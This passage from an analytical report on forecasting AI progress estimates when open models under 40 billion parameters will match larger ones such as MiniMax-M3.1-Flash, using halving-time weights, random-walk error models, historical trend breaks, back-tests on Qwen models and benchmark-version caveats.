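| Qwen3 8B | 8.2 billion | 6.80 | 8.61 | 7.22 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.2 billion | 6.98 | 9.05 | 7.07 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.0 billion | 6.59 | 8.60 | 6.76 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.3 billion | 6.00 | 7.46 | 6.59 | 4.15 |

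Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, is level with Qwen3 8B, which is about nine months newer. The even newer Qwen3.5 9B beats Llama by 0.20 points, about half the gain between the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. On this measure, two generations of progress therefore added less than one doubling of size would. At a halving time of 3.5 months, nine months alone should have matched the gain from about two and a half doublings.

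The gains vary by kind of text, which the average doesn't show. Qwen3.5 4B beats Llama 3.1 8B on computer science papers and Python with about half the parameters, but it does worse on news. Developers seem to have improved small models in the fields that most benchmarks cover, and the improvement carries over to new text in those fields. The improvement is therefore partly real, but narrower than benchmark averages suggest.

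This test also has limits. It covers only base models, so it misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. Predicting news requires many facts that are hard to fit into a small model, and new text can repeat old text. But Tan and colleagues found that models that compress technical text better also tend to score higher on MMLU, so the measure is related to ordinary test performance.

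### When a benchmark score is good enough

Inflated scores can still be very informative. Across 34 frontier models from 10 developers, Amin found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of science questions. Memorised answers to one wouldn't help with the other, so the correlation suggests that models that do well on benchmarks tend to be better in general.

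The correlation is less useful for comparing models with similar scores. Scores on one test account for about half of the variation in scores on the other, and the models span nearly two years, during which almost everything improved together. Most of the scores also come from the models' developers. A small model that gains 20 points has very probably improved, but one that comes within 2 points of a larger model may still differ considerably from it on other work.

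For many purposes, though, a small model doesn't need to match a larger one. Sorting invoices or writing short programs under close supervision requires a certain level of accuracy, and once a small model reaches it, a better model adds little. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test really measures a clearly defined task, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered it. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess. The strongest engines may keep improving for a long time, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people at chess has no use for the improvement.

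They make the same point about some dangerous abilities. The harm from a model helping someone reproduce a software vulnerability may depend mainly on whether the model can do it at all. But in a contest between attackers and defenders, the advantage may go to whoever has the better model, in which case the remaining gap matters even if both models score above 95% on a fixed test.

### Which measures to prefer

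A forecaster should therefore choose a measure that suits the prediction's purpose. Success on a fixed set of tasks is appropriate when a fixed level of ability is enough. For long unsupervised work, the length of task a model can complete or its error rate is more informative, because small differences in error rate compound over many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 97%, their scores on single steps differ by 2 percentage points. On a task with 50 independent steps and no chance to correct mistakes, they would succeed 61% and 22% of the time.

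The target in the running example, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, is also an open model, and its developer had similar reasons to tune it to public tests. Some of the inflation should therefore cancel out, as it would not in a comparison with a closed model, and it would be wrong to double the predicted time just because open models do worse on private tests. Some inflation will remain because the 40-billion-parameter model that catches up will be newer, and today's public questions could have entered its training data during the extra year or more.

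The best test of the prediction would use questions written after both models had finished training, or questions that have stayed private, and one independent evaluator would run both models under the same settings. Anyone can download the weights, so the evaluator can run both models on its own machines without showing the questions to a developer or relying on an outside host. The questions should be hard enough that the larger model gets perhaps half to three quarters of them right, and there should be enough of them to detect a small difference. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so two models scoring around 65% would have to differ by more than 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, if we treat their scores as independent.

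Public benchmarks are still useful when no such test exists, but they are better evidence that a small model hasn't caught up than that it has. If a model trails on the tests its developer is most likely to have trained it for, it probably trails on other work too.

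## How well do technology trends predict the next one to two years?

A trend measured with valid tests can still change after its last data point. The data series for small language models begin in 2023, so they are too short to show how often forecasts based on them fail. But many older technologies have decades of data, and some AI forecasts for specific dates can now be checked against what happened.

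### Tests on older technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible past date, they forecast each technology's costs up to 20 years ahead, using the six most recent yearly figures available at that date. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

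Their rule takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost and continues it from the latest figure. The model behind it is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

A forecaster who fits a straight line assumes that a bad year is temporary and the cost will return to the line. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks add up. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods. A high R² is therefore weak support for a forecast. It shows how close the past points lie to a line, but a random walk can stay close to a line for years before it drifts away.

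Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors grew with the length of the forecast at about the rate the simple model predicts. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. But the squared errors were about twice as large as the model implies. A version of the model in which good and bad years tend to cluster fitted the errors well.

Even a long and fairly steady trend gives a wide forecast range under this model. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar panels, which had become about 10% cheaper each year, but they still estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

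The data include technologies whose trends broke, so the measured errors already reflect some breaks. But Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide which ones to keep, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. This selection probably makes the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they would have been. In addition, most of the 53 technologies are chemicals whose costs fell by about 10% a year or less, far more slowly than the AI trends.

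More information about a technology doesn't necessarily improve forecasts much. An experience curve predicts cost from the total quantity produced instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that such curves forecast only slightly better than a time trend, and that the two methods usually err in the same direction.

### How quickly the error grows

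Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes and wants to predict τ years ahead. The future shocks contribute a variance of σ²τ. The drift is also only an estimate, with a variance of σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ. That contributes another σ²τ²/m, so the total variance is

σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The table applies this to a quantity that has improved tenfold a year for three years, with σ assumed to be 0.5. At that value, the annual change would be within a factor of 1.65 of the average in about two years out of three.

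| Years ahead | Standard error (in natural logarithms) | Central forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 10 times | 4 to 26 times |
| 2 | 0.91 | 100 times | 22 to 450 times |
| 5 | 1.8 | 100,000 times | 5,000 to 2 million times |

A 22-fold improvement over two years corresponds to a halving time of 5.4 months, and a 450-fold improvement to 2.7 months. The central forecast uses 3.6 months. When the drift is estimated from three years of data, the error in that estimate matters less than the shocks for the first three years of the forecast and more after that, which is why a five-year forecast is so much worse than a two-year one.

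Nobody knows σ for AI trends well, and 0.5 may be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to improve more erratically. Solar panels had a σ of 0.15. Transistors, which became 39% cheaper a year, had 0.24, and DNA sequencing, the fastest at 57%, had 0.83. One of their fitted curves gives about 0.9 for a tenfold yearly improvement, and another gives 1.8. Both extrapolate far beyond the data, but even 0.9 would widen the two-year range to between about 7 and 1,500 times.

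Estimating σ from the same three changes doesn't solve this problem. Three changes could easily give an estimate that is much too low, so the range has to be wide to allow for that. If the estimate were 0.5, the two-year range would be about 7 to 1,400 times. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error has m − 3 in the denominator, where m is the number of changes, so it gives no finite answer with three changes.

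In a random walk, measuring more models per year doesn't make the estimated drift more precise, because the estimate depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. The 51 models behind the later version of the densing law span 26 months, so they estimate the drift no more precisely than two accurate measurements 26 months apart would. The models in between help estimate σ, provided their deviations from the trend are independent.

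In AI, those deviations are clearly related, because developers copy each other's methods and train on outputs from the same large models. One invention can therefore move dozens of data points at once. Benchmarks also often rank the same few models, so agreement between their trends is weaker confirmation than it looks. The disagreement between published halving times doesn't measure σ either, since much of it comes from researchers measuring different things.

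The formula also assumes that the drift never changes. If a tenfold yearly improvement slowed to about threefold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, a one-year forecast would be about 3 times too high and a two-year forecast 10 times too high.

### When processors stopped getting faster

A well-known break of this kind happened to computer processors. For decades, their clock speed (the number of cycles they run per second) rose along with the number of transistors on a chip. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 1.5 GHz in November 2000 and at 3.06 GHz two years later. At that rate, it would have passed 6 GHz by November 2004, but it reached only 3.8 GHz. Intel did not sell a processor rated at 6 GHz until 2023.

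Clock speeds had risen so quickly because of a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k, they can also reduce the capacitance and the voltage by k and raise the clock speed by k. Each transistor then uses k² times less power and takes up k² times less area, so the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre than before.

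This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling. At low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are switched off, so by the mid-2000s engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much. If the voltage stays the same while everything else scales as before, the heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of k², about doubling with each new generation of chips. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in 2004 and turned to chips with several processors.

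Transistor counts kept rising. The first Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors, the 2004 version had 125 million, and Intel's largest desktop chips passed a billion in 2010. The trend in transistor counts showed no break, so a forecaster who used it to predict clock speeds would have been badly wrong.

Several signs were visible beforehand. Voltage was approaching a limit that engineers understood. As speeds rose, the heat produced by the fastest Pentium 4 increased from about 55 watts in 2000 to 115 watts in 2004. In 2001, Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that chips would reach the power density of a nuclear reactor within the decade if the trend continued. Speed gains were also shrinking. Speed doubled between late 2000 and late 2002, then rose 24% over the next two years.

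None of these signs showed when clock speeds would stop rising. Engineers had overcome earlier supposed limits, and Intel had expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz eventually. But the heat and voltage were good reason to forecast a wider range than past clock speeds suggested, especially on the low side. Forecasters can look for similar signs in small models, where overtraining already brings steeply diminishing returns.

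### When AI progress sped up

Progress can also accelerate beyond the earlier trend. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of models with and without reasoning training. The record for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, the overall record has risen by 14 points a year.

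A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have expected even less than 6 points a year. GPT-4 had scored 126 on the index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, had scored 130, a gain of about 3 points a year. Extending that trend to August 2025 gives about 133, but GPT-5, released that month, scored 150.

Scores jumped as soon as reasoning models arrived, and then rose faster than before. In the week OpenAI released the first two, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above its line for other models. These gains came from a new training method, so they were hard to predict from earlier scores. Developers applied the same method to small models within a year, so forecasts for those models would probably have been too low as well.

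Epoch AI drew the two trend lines after the break had occurred, when it already knew where to look. It also made simplifications, such as counting every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The individual scores are uncertain too. GPT-4's 90% interval, for example, runs from 121 to 130. But these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two rates.

Epoch AI fitted the new line to records up to June 2026, and it projects 168 points for mid-November, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. In mid-August the record was still 162.5, two points below the line, and a forecaster might have suspected a slowdown. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, near the top of the interval. Part of that difference may come from recalculating the index, since GPT-5.5 Pro gained about 2 points between two editions. A few months above or below the line are therefore poor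 evidence that the trend has changed.

### Forecasts that were too low

Experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) competed in a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated how well language models would do on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and the superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

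The institute's newer panel made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In late 2025, it asked experts to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss looks less dramatic when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous four leading models had each solved one and together had solved three different problems.

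Expert judgement was too cautious on several tests, but many panellists may not have used a trend line, so these results don't show that trend lines also underestimate progress. The questions also concerned the best models of any size, so the results are little help in estimating how far small models lag behind.

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, comes closer to testing one-year forecasts. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what the best AI scores would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

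| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The forecasts were good on the whole, although two of the starting scores were soon out of date. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers added those figures a few weeks after the survey opened, so some forecasters had an easier task than the table suggests. Most forecasters also worked in AI, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were more likely than most people to expect fast progress.

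The forecasters' reasons help explain the errors. On Cybench, some didn't extrapolate from the existing scores, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high ones. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected the score to climb quickly until it saturated, but progress slowed before then.

The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the year-end figure was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion. The old data therefore explain part of the error, but revenue also grew faster than these respondents expected, rising 4.8-fold from the correct figure. Forecasts about small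 models can easily start from outdated data too, because new ones come out every few weeks.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might develop through 2027. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, later graded the predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, developments the scenario put a year away would take about a year and a half.

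The errors varied a lot between quantities. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure changes to 75% if one averages over individual predictions instead of categories, partly because nearly half of the predictions concern computing power. For the length of coding tasks that models could complete, the result also depends on which forecast one uses for comparison. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace of the project's own forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

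The same team graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and put the pace at roughly 70 to 90%. The higher figure doesn't show that progress had sped up, because the team had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The forecasters also graded their own work, although they reported that events had fallen behind it. The exercise shows that a forecast can get the direction right and still be many months early, but one scenario can't show that fast forecasts are usually wrong.

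### Back-tests of benchmark scores

The most direct evidence on extrapolation comes from testing it on past models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) divides earlier models into four equal-sized groups. It fits a trend to the first group and predicts the second, then fits the first two and predicts the third, and so on. It counts errors only for frontier models.

The best method predicts a general ability score from a model's release date, then uses that score to predict its benchmark score. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 0.082, or about 8 percentage points. Using chess-style Elo ratings in place of the ability score raised the error to 9.5 points. An error of 8 points is respectable, but it is slightly lower than it would be in real use because the researchers chose the method after comparing several on the same data. Each test also covers the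 next group of models instead of a fixed number of months, so the result does not directly give the error of a one-year or two-year forecast.

Errors in a score also look smaller than the corresponding errors in model size. If doubling a model's parameters adds 7 points on a test, an 8-point error corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in model size. A forecast can therefore be fairly accurate about next year's scores and still be wrong by more than a factor of two about the model size needed to reach them.

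## How should a forecaster handle a one-to-two-year horizon?

Published halving times differ too much for a forecaster to pick one with confidence. Weighting several of them still gives a usable probability, provided the forecast is precise enough to be proved wrong.

### Fixing the claim

In the running example, the target is MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, which has 428 billion total parameters, and the small model can have at most 40 billion. The forecast period starts on 1 December 2026. A small model matches the target if it does about as well on a broad set of new or private questions when one independent evaluator runs both models.

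A forecaster needs to know a test's version as well as its name, because scores from different versions may not be comparable. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, scored 45 on the Intelligence Index at its release in February 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026). The same weights score 34 on version 4.1.1 of the index in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*, and 18 on version 4.3.2 in Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.5-Pro vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis had brought in harder tests. A newer small model, Qwen3.8 27B, scores 52 on version 4.1.1 and only 20 on version 5.0.2, as Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* shows. A forecaster who ignored the versions could compare 20 with 34, or 52 with 18, and reach opposite conclusions about the two models.

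A score near a test's maximum is also a poor forecasting target. *The LLM Time Machine* projects that the best local model of April 2027 will score around 90% or more on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.6 27B had already scored 86% and 88%, so a gain of a few points would confirm the projection. The projection has no error range, so a reader can't tell how large a miss would count against it.

### Choosing the rates

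Forecasters should extrapolate from total parameter counts at a fixed score, which many comparisons don't do. For example, Qwen3.6 27B came 19 months after Qwen2.5 72B, which looks like a halving time of 13 months. But the newer model also scored much higher, so a model that only matched the old one could have been much smaller than 27B.

In a more useful comparison, Osman says that Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models surpassed Llama 3.1 405B about 21 months after its release. Both designs are dense. The reduction in parameters equals 3.9 halvings, or one every 5.4 months. A small model may have surpassed Llama earlier, which would make the true halving time shorter. Osman doesn't name a test, though, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

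Halving times of 3.5, 7 and 14 months cover most of the evidence. The densing law gives 3.5 months. Seven months lies between the 5.6 and 9 months implied by a twentyfold and a sixfold yearly fall in training compute, and 14 months is close to the figure implied by the older, threefold estimate for pre-training.

Suppose a forecaster assigns weights of 25%, 45% and 20% to these rates, and the remaining 10% to no match at all. These are assumptions, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others. The middle rate gets the most weight because the fastest describes record models on five older benchmarks, and the slowest comes from data that end before reasoning models appeared. Going from 428 billion to 40 billion parameters takes 3.4 halvings.

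| Assumption | Weight | Time to a match | Probability of a match by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time of 3.5 months | 25% | 12 months | 25% |
| Halving time of 7 months | 45% | 24 months | 70% |
| Halving time of 14 months | 20% | 48 months | 90% |
| No match | 10% | – | – |

The forecast is therefore about 25% for 1 December 2027 and 70% for 1 December 2028. Averaging the three halving times first would hide these probabilities, because the weighted average of 7.6 months puts the match at 26 months and seems to rule out both dates.

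### Floors, breaks and deadlines

The next step is to check whether the forecast would violate a known limit. Overtraining alone can't produce a tenfold reduction from a target like this one, so all three rates depend on developers continuing to improve their data and methods. The number of facts a model can store is a firmer limit, but it applies to only part of a broad test. Neither limit rules out a match, but both are reasons to give "no match" some weight.

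Trends can also break. The 10% covers a break on the slow side, for example if developers stop releasing good small models, or if small models remain unable to evaluate their own work on long tasks. The table has no row for a break on the fast side, but a forecaster could add one by moving 5 of the 25 points to a halving time of 2 months, which would produce a match after about 7 months. This would raise the chance of a match by next summer from zero to 5% and leave the answers for 12 and 24 months the same.

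The table's precision is also misleading because each deadline falls almost exactly when a match would arrive under one of the rates, so a slightly longer halving time would miss it. If each row instead stands for a range, with the true arrival time within a factor of 1.4 of the stated one about two times in three, the forecast drops to about 14% at 12 months and 47% at 24.

On the other hand, the target may be easier to match than its parameter count suggests. If the best current methods could match MiniMax-M3.1-Flash with half its parameters, a small model would need 2.4 halvings instead of 3.4. With the same ranges, the forecast would be 28% at 12 months and 66% at 24 months. The original forecasts of 25% and 70% are defensible only if the target has more parameters than its performance requires.

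### Coding and obscure facts

The weights should change with the ability in question. The table gives one possible set for each.

| Test | 3.5 months | 7 months | 14 months | No match | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mix | 25% | 45% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| Coding alone | 45% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 45% | 85% |
| Obscure facts, without search | 1% | 4% | 15% | 80% | 1% | 5% |

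Forecasters should assume faster rates for coding because programs can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Qubrid AI's *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks* (2026), from a company that sells access to the model, compares it with Qwen3.6 27B, released four months earlier. By Alibaba's figures, the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 13.3% to 42.2%. GPQA Diamond rose only from 87.8% to 89.2%, though it had less room to improve. The two models have the same size and nearly the same architecture, and Qubrid AI attributes the gain to further training after pre-training. Alibaba ran the coding tests itself and created some of the other tests in the comparison, so a forecaster shouldn't take the size of the jump at face value.

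Artificial Analysis measured 30% accuracy for Qwen3.5-397B on AA-Omniscience, which tests obscure facts. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of size, that result and Liquid AI's results for the smaller Qwen3.5 models imply about 20 to 23% for a 40-billion-parameter model of that generation. Closing the gap between the two sizes would take close to a decade at the slow rate of improvement measured for factual recall, so even 5% is a generous estimate of the chance that it closes within two years.

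### The same forecast made in February 2026

A forecaster could have applied the weights for a broad test to Qwen3.5-397B on the day it came out. Going from 397 billion parameters to 40 billion takes 3.3 halvings, so the forecaster would have expected a 40-billion-parameter model to match it in February 2027 at the earliest, but on some tests a match came within ten weeks.

Alibaba's Qwen team released its 397-billion-parameter model on 16 February and Qwen3.5-27B on 24 February, according to its release notes. The smaller model lost to the larger one on 28 of 32 published tests, according to LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* (2026). Qwen3.6 27B followed in April, and Alibaba claimed that it beat the 397-billion-parameter model "across all major coding benchmarks", as Willison recorded in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”* (2026). Qwen3.6 27B was a 55.6 GB download, or 16.8 GB at 4 bits, compared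 with 807 GB for the 397-billion-parameter model.

The smaller model led the larger one by only one percentage point on SWE-bench Verified, 77.2% to 76.2%, according to *Qwen3.6-27B opens a smaller, sharper path to coding*. But across 14 published tests, LLM Stats credits the larger model with nine wins, mostly in knowledge and reasoning, and the smaller one with five, in coding and competition mathematics.

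Qwen3.8 27B, released in August, came closer to matching the older 397-billion-parameter model overall on the developer's tests. It scored 89.2% on GPQA Diamond and 79.5% on IFBench, which measures instruction following. *Qwen 3.5*, a guide to the older family, gives 88.4% and 76.5% for the larger model. The lead on GPQA Diamond is fewer than two questions.

Independent scores are more favourable to the small models. The table uses two versions of the Intelligence Index, so only scores in the same column are comparable. A dash means there is no score to compare.

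| Model | Spring 2026, with reasoning | Spring 2026, without reasoning | Version 4.1.1, with reasoning | Version 4.1.1, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45 | 40 | 34 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 46 | 37 | 38 | – |
| Qwen3.8 27B | – | – | 52 | 35 |

On a broad independent index, a model under 40 billion parameters clearly matched Qwen3.5-397B within six months. With reasoning, Qwen3.6 27B led the larger model by one point on the spring version of the index and by four on version 4.1.1. Qwen3.8 27B then led by 18 points, and even without reasoning it scored one point higher than the larger model did with it. The spring scores for Qwen3.5-27B come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the score of 46 for Qwen3.6 27B comes from the Hugging Face laptop series.

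Without reasoning, Qwen3.6 27B scored lower than the 397-billion-parameter model in coding, although Alibaba had claimed that it won every coding comparison. Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 27B (Non-reasoning)* (2026) relays a score of 26.6 from Artificial Analysis, while Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026) gives 37.4 for the larger model, apparently also without reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small mixture-of-experts model with only 3 billion active parameters, lost to the 397-billion-parameter model on 18 of 19 tests in LLM Stats' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B vs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026).

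The small effect of size on scores in this family explains the April result better than rapid shrinkage does, since that would mean one halving every 17 days. On version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* gives Qwen3.5-35B-A3B a score of 30, and its *GLM-5.2 vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* gives the 122-billion-parameter version 33. The 397-billion-parameter version has eleven times as many total parameters as the 35-billion one but scores only four points higher. Between April and August, Alibaba added 14 points to its 27-billion-parameter model without making it any larger. The small dense models also use 27 billion parameters on each token, while the 397-billion-parameter model uses 17 billion.

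MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has a similar design, so it may also be easier to match than its size suggests. It leads the best small model by 12 points on the Progress Index. The small-model record rose by at most 3 points between Qwen3.8 27B in August and Nanbeige4.3-33B in November. At that rate, a match would be about a year away. The usual lag behind closed models suggests a match by June 2027. If the Progress Index were the test, a forecaster would have good reason to raise the 12-month figure from 25% to perhaps 50%.

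The stricter test is a reason for more caution. The developer's own results were mixed at first, and the small models needed long reasoning to get their best scores. But this is a single back-test on a target whose outcome was already known, so it is a reason to adjust the weights, not discard them.

### Settling the forecast

The back-test also shows that a forecaster should settle some details in advance, including how much reasoning the model will use. Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on version 4.1.1 of the index at its highest reasoning setting, 44 at medium and 35 without reasoning. Qubrid AI reports that the model used 160 million output tokens on the index at the highest setting, while the median for comparable models was 48 million.

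Reasoning tokens can make a model impractical on a home computer. In Willison's test, Qwen3.8 27B used 22,276 reasoning tokens on one drawing before producing a 3,223-token answer. Qwen3.6 27B, which has nearly the same architecture, ran on his laptop at about 26 tokens per second. At that speed, the drawing would take more than 16 minutes. A fair rule might let each model use its best setting but limit the small one to twice as many tokens as the target.

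The forecaster also needs a rule for compression. If the question is about parameter counts, the evaluator can run both models at full precision. If it is about what a gaming card can do, the evaluator should test the 4-bit version that people would use.

With 2,000 questions and scores of about 65%, two equally good models could differ by 3 points through chance alone, assuming their scores are independent. The evaluator might therefore count a small model as matching the target if it scores within 2 points of it. Testing ten candidates and keeping the best would favour a lucky one, so the evaluator should test the winner on a second set of questions before declaring a match.

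If no model has matched the target by 1 December 2027, the forecast for the second year also changes. The 3.5-month row is ruled out, which leaves 75 of the original 100 points. The 7-month row has 45 of those 75, so the chance of a match by 1 December 2028 falls from 70% to 60%.

### Osman's forecast for a 32 GB card

Osman forecast GLM-5.2-class ability on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027 and called the forecast conservative. It requires a halving time of about 4.3 months. Only the fastest row meets that, so the forecast has a 25% chance under the weights for a broad test.

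On one index, the forecast almost came true about 15 months early. On 17 August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the model was one point behind GLM-5.2 at its highest setting. With reasoning switched off, both models score 35.

Whether this counts depends on what "GLM-5.2-class" means, which Osman didn't define. At medium effort, Qwen3.8 27B scores nine points below GLM-5.2's best, and a 4-bit version on an RTX 5090 would probably lose another point or more. Qwen is also 28 times smaller than GLM-5.2, so it can't hold nearly as many facts. The comparison is hard to repeat on newer tests because Artificial Analysis' Japanese page for GLM-5.2, *GLM-5.2の知能、性能、料金の分析*, shows no score on the current index.

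Osman's account of an earlier prediction has the same problem. He says he predicted in December that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, and that this happened by March. He cites no benchmark, so the reported success is hard to count as evidence about his method. The August result is much better evidence than this that 18 months was a cautious estimate, at least for scores on a public index.

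### Pateder's forecast for a 16 GB laptop

Pateder looks further ahead in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* and predicts that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5 will run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory by early 2029. He measures models by the Intelligence Index, assumes that open-weight models are about four months behind on benchmarks, and leaves out any improvement in laptops. He warns that performance in real use will probably take another 6 to 12 months to catch up.

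Anthropic keeps the size of Fable 5 secret, so the implied halving time depends on a guess at its size. A 16 GB laptop can hold about 20 billion parameters at 4 bits if the cache and everything else take 5 GB. February 2029 is 32 months after Fable 5's release in June 2026.

| Assumed size of Fable 5 | Reduction needed | Halving time for benchmark parity | Halving time for real-world parity |
|---|---|---|---|
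| 2 trillion | 100 times | 4.8 months | 5.7 to 6.6 months |
| 5 trillion | 250 times | 4.0 months | 4.8 to 5.5 months |
| 10 trillion | 500 times | 3.6 months | 4.2 to 4.9 months |

The forecast looks bold by this measure because it requires close to the densing law's rate for almost three years, but it looks cautious when measured as a lag. Models that fit on a gaming card have usually matched frontier scores in 6 to 12 months. Going from 40 to 20 billion parameters requires one more halving, which takes 3.5 to 14 months at the three rates. The total is about 10 to 26 months, less than Pateder's 32.

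The two measures disagree because small models have caught up on tests faster than we would expect from their parameter counts. If Fable 5 had 5 trillion parameters and a 40-billion-parameter model matched its scores in a year, the size needed for those scores would have halved every 1.7 months. Some of that speed probably comes from tests that overstate small models' abilities, and some from frontier models that are larger than their scores require. Pateder's extra 6 to 12 months are a sensible allowance for the tests' overstatement, although he doesn't explain how he chose them.

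If the forecast in the running example had concerned public benchmarks, adding the same 6 to 12 months would move the middle row's match from 24 months to between 30 and 36. The chance of real-world parity within two years would then fall from 70% to 25%. That correction is too large for an open target, whose own scores are probably inflated too.

### What a mistake costs

Two people can accept the same probabilities and still plan for different dates. Suppose someone has to be ready when a small model reaches some ability. Each month of being unprepared costs a, and each month of being ready too early costs b. If T is the arrival date, the date d with the lowest expected cost satisfies

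P(T < d) = b / (a + b).

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the right side is one half, so the person should plan for the median, which is about 24 months in the running example. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, the right side is 10%, and the date moves to about 12 months. At a ratio of 99 to 1, the right side is 1%. The original table can't be used to find that date because its fastest row already has a weight of 25%. With the extra row for a 2-month halving time, the date is about 7 months.

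For someone buying a home computer, buying too early and buying too late are about equally bad. A card bought too early sits partly idle, while buying too late means paying for a hosted model for a few more months. Osman keeps his older RTX 3090 cards because he expects better models for them within a year or two, which is a bet on the median forecast. A buyer can also wait until the model exists and then test it, so the forecast matters less for anyone who doesn't have to order hardware far ahead.

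A government worried about dangerous abilities can't wait in this way. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the option of restraining AI development later. It considers a plan that would ban training runs above a compute limit and move AI chips into monitored data centres. Better methods weaken such a limit because developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability.

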